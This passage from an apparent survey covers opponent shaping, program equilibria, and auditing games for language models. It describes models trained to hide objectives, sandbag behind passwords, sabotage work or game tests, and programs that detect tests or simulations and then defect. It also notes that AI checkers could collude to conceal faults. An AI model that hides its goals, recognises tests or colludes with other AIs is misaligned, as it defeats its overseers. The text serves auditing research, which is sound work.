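| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

Both of M-FOS's opponents averaged less than the −2 they could have guaranteed by always defecting. Against the naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the opponent mostly cooperates. It then alternates between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to keep the opponent cooperating. The opponent can't respond in time because it changes its policy only slightly after each game. The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS only drew with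 LOLA.

In these experiments, M-FOS still received both players' policies before choosing its next one, so it had the opponent's complete table. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes a version that receives all the players' policy parameters. In the Coin Game, however, M-FOS received only records of the previous games. It averaged 44.26 points, while its opponent, a standard reinforcement learning program, averaged −24.62.

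The main drawback of M-FOS is that it needs many opponents to practise on. Each training batch in the prisoner's dilemma contained 4,096 sequences, or about 410,000 opponent updates. Every sequence began with a newly initialised opponent, which requires resetting everything the opponent has learned as well as its memory of the current game. A shaper facing a single real opponent can't restart it, so it has to practise on substitutes, which may learn differently.

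*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies M-FOS to one network that keeps its memory from game to game. The network can track an opponent's learning through play alone, but it must first be trained against opponents that learn.

### Using the opponent's rewards

LOQA, which Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, introduced, replaces the opponent's parameters with estimates of how much each action is worth to it. If Q₂(b) is the opponent's expected total payoff after action b, LOQA assumes that

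probability of b = exp(Q₂(b)) / sum of exp(Q₂) over all actions

If defecting is worth 4 to the opponent and cooperating is worth 3, the formula gives a 27% chance of cooperation. If the shaper punishes defection so that its value falls to 2, the chance rises to 73%. The shaper can estimate this effect from games in which it sees the opponent's rewards, without simulating a learning step.

This makes LOQA much faster to train than POLA. On the usual 3-by-3 Coin Game grid, training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA. LOQA also met the strictest standard for cooperating and resisting exploitation in every run on grids up to 6 by 6, while POLA and M-FOS never met it on grids larger than 3 by 3.

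In exchange, the shaper has to know the opponent's rewards, and the opponent has to act roughly as the formula predicts. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape opponents that act differently. Each of their agents trained against current and past copies of itself, so it didn't have to guess an unfamiliar opponent's rewards. The basic algorithm also assumes access to the opponent's action values, though according to the paper, the shaper could use its own estimates instead.

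### Shaping language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in the prisoner's dilemma and in two games about dividing items. This happened even though language models have learned a good deal about human cooperation, which might seem to make mutual defection less likely. The greedy models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative when it used little reasoning.

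Piche and colleagues consider LOLA impractical for language models because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Written out in full, the matrix of second derivatives for two models with 2 billion parameters each would have 4 × 10^18 entries. They instead adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. If A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the agent and its partner, training reinforces each of the agent's actions in proportion to

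A₁ + βγ · A₂ · (discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages)

Here β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is the discount factor. The second term favours actions that help the partner if the game has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly, so the agent learns to reciprocate.

Training requires the partner's rewards, but the finished model plays using only its own observations. In all three games, the trained models achieved higher joint payoffs than greedy ones and resisted exploitation. A naive learner learned to cooperate when it trained against a fixed copy of such a model.

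A language model can also shape how another learns without seeing its rewards or parameters. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, play five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The opponent updated its weights after every game, while the shaper updated its own only after all five, to maximise its total payoff. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's actions and a count of how often each outcome had occurred.

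| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then gradually stopped until it almost always defected. The opponent learned to keep cooperating, even though it could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It may by then have defected too rarely to discover that defecting would earn it more. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they hunt the stag together, the same method helped both players, whereas most pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares.

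Seeing the counts wasn't enough, since a naive learner with a similar summary did not achieve the same effect. The shaper also needed an opponent that kept updating while they trained together. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each opponent, so they did not show that one shaper could exploit a model it had not trained against. They used only one small model and two-action games in which the players could not talk to each other.

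### Recent substitutes for the parameters

Several methods from 2026 build their own model of the other agent. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) fits models to other agents' public actions and differentiates through those models, much as LOLA does with estimated parameters. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains a sequence model on recorded play and uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds before each move. The training data starts with 200,000 recorded games of 100 rounds each, and each training phase adds another 20,000 games.

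*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) differentiates through the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. The shaper assumes that the opponent updates those beliefs by an approximate form of Bayes' rule, and works out how its own actions will change them. In more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how accurately the shaper could estimate the value of a position.

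*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents DUOS, a method that uses private information about opponents only during training. DUOS learns a learning rule in the form of a network. After each match, the network calculates how to change DUOS's policy, using how often each situation arose, what the opponent did there and what DUOS earned. Once training is over, the network stays fixed, and DUOS has no access to its opponent's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule.

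DUOS initially trained in sequences of 100 matches, 40% of them against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and the rest against agents that almost always took the same action. It then went through six rounds of training that included opponents designed to exploit it, which had access to its current policy before choosing their own. In a tournament covering four matrix games and the Coin Game, it had the highest average score, ahead of methods that had access to their opponents' policies or parameters. But its training opponents were all simulated, and it has not yet played against people or language models.

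## Programs that read each other's code and programs that run it

Opponent shaping takes many games, because a learning opponent responds only to what happens in play. If both players reveal their policies beforehand, each policy can respond to the other directly. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

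Suppose the programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the three-row example. Players who choose their actions directly both defect and earn 1 each. In a program game, a player who switches to a program that defects may also change what the other program does. This can make cooperation worthwhile even with no later rounds in which to punish defection.

### Matching the text

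The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004) formalised it in an earlier paper, also called *Program equilibrium*, using the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can compare with their own. Comparing files requires white-box access but no understanding of what the code does.

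Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can support, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could still earn if the others tried to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, with both defecting against any program other than the agreed one. The players would then earn 1.8 and 3.8 on average. The first player would earn at most 1 by switching to another program, because the second would then defect.

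An extra space is enough to break text matching. In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games, gives the example of one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other because their text differs.

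Programs that look for a telltale phrase instead of an exact match can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament, programs checked whether their opponent's code contained particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that can cooperate without having identical code. The basic program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

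Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, provided they can consider long enough proofs. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two copies would do, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

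The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate:

1. If P has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
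4. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate". A real program also has to stop searching at some point, so Critch and colleagues limit the search to proofs of at most k characters and use a version of the theorem that holds when k is large enough.

The same argument can produce mutual defection. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns CUPOD into DUPOC, so two copies of CUPOD prove that they will both defect, and then defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. If k is only 10, no useful proof fits, so the two copies cooperate. Giving them more capacity to analyse each other lowers their payoffs from 3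 to 1.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a specific proof system in which exchanging the two actions turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. In that system, one program's proof search succeeds exactly when the other's does, so the two programs take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

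### What proof search costs

Critch and colleagues' programs search for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100. A program could instead start with a proof that its designers already know. If the first string it checks is the proof that two copies of DUPOC cooperate, the search ends in a fraction of a second. But a stored proof helps less the more the two programs differ, and relying on one gives up some of the flexibility that proofs were supposed to add.

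A program's cooperation can be hard to prove even when it is certain. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, this search must fail, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove that the search fails, and that proof might be longer than DUPOC's limit allows. Whether the proof is short enough depends on an open question in logic about the lengths of proofs.

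DUPOC therefore cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives other players a reason to write clear code. But the need for verification is a serious limitation for players whose policies are neural networks, since existing proof methods handle only small networks. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives this limitation as a reason to run the other program instead.

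### Running the other program

A program could run its opponent and copy the resulting action, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the input, and copies the resulting action.

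When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability ε at every step. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty. The average number of simulations in a chain is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 if ε is 0.1. Oesterheld compares the method to tit-for-tat, with the simulated move replacing the partner's move in the previous round.

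Running the other program requires only query access, because this method uses the program's output and never examines how it works. The only input it gives the other program is its own code. Differences in the spacing or wording of the other program's code don't matter unless they change the output, and the method works even if that program is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

To see whether cooperation is an equilibrium, suppose a deviator submits a program that cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability

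c = ε + (1 − ε)p

The deviator's average payoff is

3pc + 5(1 − p)c + (1 − p)(1 − c) = 1 + 4c − p − pc

Substituting for c gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

This equals 3 at p = 1. The p² term is negative, so the curve bends downwards, and p = 1 is the best choice if the curve is still rising or level there. The slope at p = 1 is 1 − 3ε, so full cooperation is the best reply when ε is at most 1/3.

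| ε | Deviator always defects | Deviator cooperates half the time | Deviator always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. In that game, ε can be as high as 2/3.

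A small ε also protects the simulating program better. Against an opponent that always defects, the program earns 1 − ε on average, compared with the 1 it would get by defecting every time. But reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the average number of simulations from 9 to 99. Filan finds this repetition wasteful compared with a proof, whose length does not depend on ε. Oesterheld suggests that a program could recognise common cases and calculate the result without running every simulation.

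### When a program can recognise a simulation

The calculation uses the same p for the deviator's behavior in a simulation and in the real game. This step fails if the deviator can tell the two apart, because it can then cooperate in every simulation, which makes c equal to 1, and defect in the real game. In that case the deviator earns 5 and the simulating program earns 0.

In the formal game, the deviator receives the same input whether it is being simulated or actually playing, so it can't distinguish the two. A program on an ordinary computer might detect a simulation from the clock, the available memory or a missing network connection.

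Imperfect recognition can be enough. Suppose the deviator recognises a simulation with probability d, never mistakes the real game for one, and always cooperates when it recognises a simulation. Repeating the calculation shows that full cooperation in the remaining cases is its best choice only if

(1 − ε)(1 − d) ≥ 2/3

With ε = 0.1, cooperation breaks down once the deviator recognises more than about 26% of simulations. If it recognises 50% and defects whenever it doesn't recognise one, the other program cooperates 55% of the time and the deviator earns 1 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.2.

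### Do the three methods work together?

| Method | What it uses | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | The exact text | Almost none | Any difference in wording prevents cooperation |
| Proving cooperation | Code that it can reason about | A search that can take exponential time | Some cooperation is too hard to prove |
| Running the program | The output for one input | About 1/ε runs | A program that recognises simulations can exploit it |

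Text-matching programs defect against both of the other types. But Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the simulating program and several proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, so players do not have to agree on a method in advance. For example, DUPOC can prove that the simulating program will cooperate if DUPOC does, so Löb's theorem leads to cooperation, much as it does when DUPOC plays against a copy of itself.

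Both DUPOC and the simulating program also cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when they could earn 5 by defecting. To detect this opportunity, they would have to check how the other program would respond to defection, which is an off-path observation.

PrudentBot, one of Barasz and colleagues' programs, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The simulating program fails the second condition because it has probability ε of cooperating with a program that always defects. Oesterheld therefore relaxes that condition, requiring only that the opponent would defect with probability at least θ. The modified PrudentBot and the simulating program then cooperate with each other as long as θ is at most 1 − ε.

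A program that also simulated the opponent's response to defection would need a second run, and the number of runs could then grow at every level. Oesterheld also doubts that exploiting unconditional cooperators is always wise. A player might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and others that check how their opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. An opponent that defected against the unconditional cooperator would gain in that match but lose in the others.

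### Simulation with three or more players

The number of runs grows in this way whenever a program has to simulate two opponents. Each program then starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations. With ε = 0.1, the average is 1.8, so the tenth level alone would contain about 360 simulations on average, and the process may never end.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program first draw a random number of steps for an imaginary repeated game. The program then simulates every program, including itself, at earlier steps and responds to the history. It controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that similar programs draw shorter games. The process ends with probability 1, but the average running time is infinite for small ε unless the programs store and reuse results.

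This method can support any average payoffs that are better for every player than being punished, but not if the programs lack a shared source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, though at most two can do so. If any two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split that leaves everyone with 9. One lawyer can't stop a defector, so both other pirates must hire one at the same time for this punishment to work.

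Suppose the first pirate's program uses its random numbers to defect three-quarters of the time. The other two pirates' programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each simulation shows a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other simulation and of what the first pirate actually does. Both simulations show a defection only 9/16 of the time. Whether the other two respond by hiring lawyers or by defecting, the first pirate averages at least 10.66 gold pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. With shared random numbers, both simulations would show exactly what the first pirate was about to do.

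Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based method can support every outcome that text matching can. This limit does not apply in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoffs by an amount that does not depend on the other actions.

### Deviations that the other player can't see

Each of these programs receives the other program in full. Duclaux and colleagues study *partial transparency*, in which each program instead receives a signal about the other, formally a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. The signal could reflect a few test results, or just the knowledge that both programs come from the same company.

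They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing the signal. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any signal that program might receive and any action, there must be another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action after that signal. Duclaux and colleagues then prove the following theorem:

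If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

"Pure" means that the players do not randomise. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and take actions a₁ and a₂, but player 1 would earn more by playing some action x against a₂. Player 1 can switch to a program that plays x but gives player 2's program the same signal as before. Player 2's program still plays a₂, so player 1 gains, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The same argument applies to player 2. Conversely, any pure equilibrium of the original game remains one if both players submit programs that ignore their signals and always take the equilibrium actions.

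In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem rules out every outcome except mutual defection. It does not apply under full transparency, because any two different programs can then be told apart.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the idea to testing. Suppose each player sees how the other's program responds to 1,000 test inputs, and the real game then uses an input that was not among them. A program can pass every test and still defect in the real game, much as the combination lock cooperates until it meets one particular sequence. If both players can do this, no pure equilibrium leads to cooperation. Even a million tests would not change this result as long as the programs could still tell the real input from the test inputs.

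Testing can therefore deter defection only if the tested program can't distinguish test inputs from real ones. Oesterheld's simulating program meets this condition in the formal game, because it tests its opponent on the opponent's real input.

Secret tests drawn at random from the inputs that could arise in the real game would also help. The theorem does not cover them, because it assumes that a given program always produces the same signal. A program that defects on 1% of those inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 such tests, but it defects in only 1% of real games.

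### How much transparency cooperation needs

At partial transparency, the answer depends on how cautious the programs are. Duclaux and colleagues studied a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. When a program received an uncertain signal, it worked out how it would treat each possible opponent. It cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, so a higher α means more caution.

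Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. Some signals reflected how similarly two programs behaved, and others reflected how similar their code was. For each level of transparency, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for those based on code. With α = 1, where programs required certainty, cooperation needed full transparency.

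These thresholds apply to a library of eight short programs and could be quite different for another library. They also depend on an assumption about the open question of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Greater cooperation is not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, which could cooperate by concealing each other's faults. A designer might then want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

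### Programs written and read by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read and write such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it was not just recognising familiar names.

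Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers, perhaps partly because the correct answer could vary from run to run. Running a deterministic strategy's code for ten rounds gives the right answer every time, and the researchers obtained their answer key this way. Reading the code would be more useful for questions that a few runs can't answer, such as whether any sequence of moves would make a strategy defect, but the test did not include such questions.

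In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, the agents submitted new programs, which received each other's code and played ten rounds. An agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

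Another language model classified the strategies. In its classifications, the agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they often wrote code designed to mislead a reader. However, they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs, and they lost only moderately when exploited.

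The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents increasingly relied on the history of play and rewrote their programs between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which need no access to code. These experiments show that models can write programs that read code, but they don't show that reading code sustains cooperation between them. A single round would test this better, because the programs would have no history to rely on.

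The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models can also write formal proofs about such programs. Duclaux and colleagues used agents based on Claude models to write most of a 159,000-line formal version of their theory in about two months, and a computer can check the proofs regardless of who wrote them. The proofs establish what DUPOC and similar programs would do, but running the programs' searches remains impractical.

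### The cost of being readable

When one player's gain is the other's loss, a program can do worse if its opponent can read its code. A rock-paper-scissors program that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that reads it. A program that picks each option with equal probability is safe to publish, but only if its random numbers stay private. Oesterheld points out that trading firms have little reason to show competitors how their algorithms work. An auctioneer, by contrast, often publishes the rule for choosing a winner so that bidders can respond to it.

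Transparency can help both players in the prisoner's dilemma, but even there it can hurt a player with the wrong program. An unconditional cooperator earns 0 against a program that reads its code, such as PrudentBot, which defects because the cooperator would cooperate even with a defector. Publishing a program can also help an attacker prepare. For example, researchers used old versions of KataGo to train an adversary.

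Critch and colleagues extend the warning to organisations, whose rules and procedures can work like source code. Two organisations that behave like CUPOD may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. Opening their records could then cause both to defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that an organisation that expects to reveal its inner workings should first adopt a policy closer to DUPOC's and cooperate once it has good evidence that the other side will.

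## Auditing a language model with and without its weights

The programs in those games were short enough for another program to read. Llama 3.3, an open language model that many auditing studies use, has 70 billion weights, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them directly. An auditor who has the weights must turn them into something interpretable, and the result may or may not reveal more than talking to the model would. Researchers test whether it does with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it.

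### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The flaw involved *reward models*, programs that score a language model's responses during training. The researchers invented biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model to exploit these biases whether or not users would want that.

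Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training. The model first learned from documents about 52 biases, then learned to act on them and to hide its objective. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give very low scores to responses that admit to flaws in training, so secrecy was itself part of the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it:

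| Teams | Conversation | Weights | Training data | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| One | Yes | No | No | No |

This result suggests that wider access helps, but one team is weak evidence. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the team with less access would still have had a one in four chance of being that team. The game also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more, because the winning teams had both.

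The two are hard to separate even within a single tool. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In the original game, the autoencoder had been trained on the documents about the biases, so some of what it revealed may have come from the training data.

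Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 and used a public autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. They found a feature that activates where the model exploits a bias, for example by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But they found it using prompts from the model's own training data, and it also activates on chemistry terms. They are unsure whether it would have led a team to the objective.

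Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game many times. An agent that could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, so access to the weights alone does not explain the agents' success. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

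Queries could also have provided a lead. One trick makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own response, which requires an interface that accepts raw text, unlike ordinary chat. With the original model, 1.2% of these samples revealed something about the biases, so a set of 100 had a 70% chance of including at least one that did. Another trick asks the model to continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person, and 11.4% of those samples revealed something about the biases. In the rebuilt model, further training in concealment reduced both rates to nearly zero.

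### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Each model was then trained either weakly or strongly against confessing, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

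The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. None of the tools searched the training data, so this is a cleaner comparison of weights with queries than the original game. The best tools used only queries:

| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
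|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many responses whose first words were supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty (internal) | 22.3% |

In the three most successful cases, a second language model produced a wide range of inputs and returned all the answers. When the agent had to use the same three techniques by itself, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with conversation alone. It often didn't try them, and it never used raw-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

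The five internal tools helped or hurt depending on how the model had learned its behaviour and how well it concealed it:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

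One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 attempts with *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with two of the query tools.

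By contrast, no internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write user messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input format of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting activations towards honesty was misleading because the altered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have.

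These failures reflect the limits of the auditor as much as those of the tools. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help. The behaviours were also planted through narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a fault that developed gradually would.

Internal tools look better when the auditor already knows what to ask, which the agent in AuditBench had to work out first. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) withhold particular facts. One refuses to reveal the user's gender, but its activations during the refusal clearly indicate "female". *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that its method beat every earlier internal tool on three such secret-keeping tasks and at least matched the best query methods on two of them.

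### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the agent cannot raise a false alarm about an innocent one. Two other games included harmless models:

| What the guilty models did | What the auditors could use | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged work without hiding it | Transcripts of automated tests | 2 hours | 5 of 5 |
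| Underperformed on purpose | Queries and activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| The same models | Further training as well | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five versions of a Claude model. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher read those with the most worrying scores. The researcher identified all three saboteurs, but the agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one, because the evidence against the other two got lost among the transcripts.

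In the other game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and they were much harder to detect. These models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which worked much like the combination lock's secret sequence. To make the poor results convincing, the team that trained the models had them imitate a model that really was weaker. It also gave the models that were not underperforming on purpose odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

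At first, the auditors caught one of the two guilty models, missed the other and accused all three innocent ones. Calling every model innocent would have been correct for three of the five. *Probes*, simple classifiers that read activations, correctly indicated deception in one guilty model, but the odd habits also triggered them. The auditors had trouble deciding which results to trust.

Training the models worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, every guilty model performed at its full ability. Some innocent models improved too, so the auditors still could not reliably tell which models were guilty. A developer who only wants to remove the underperformance could train all the models this way without identifying the guilty ones.

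### What a model says and what its activations encode

An auditor can also compare a model's stated beliefs with its activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) did this with three open models in games with hidden information. In one game, the model repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers asked the model to estimate the opponent's strategy and trained a linear probe to predict that strategy from the model's activations.

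The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons, including this one. This may be only because the activations record past moves, from which the probe can calculate the answer. A similar predictor that used the raw history identified the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the activations may hold little more than a count of actions. But this kind of predictor was near chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was. In those cases, the model had apparently computed something that its statements didn't fully reflect.

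The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of the repeated games, a best response to the strategy that the probe decoded from the activations would have earned more than the model's own play. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor who relied on the activations alone would therefore overestimate how well the model plays.

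The researchers could train the probe on the right answers because they had chosen each opponent's strategy, but someone looking for an unknown objective doesn't have those answers.

### Why actions do not fix goals

Even a complete and accurate record of a policy leaves open what the agent wants. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which rewards would make a given policy optimal. One answer always works, which is a reward of c at every step whatever happens. With a discount factor γ, every policy then earns

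c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Every policy does equally well under this reward, so all of them are optimal. An agent could be pursuing it perfectly whether it always cooperates, always defects or acts at random.

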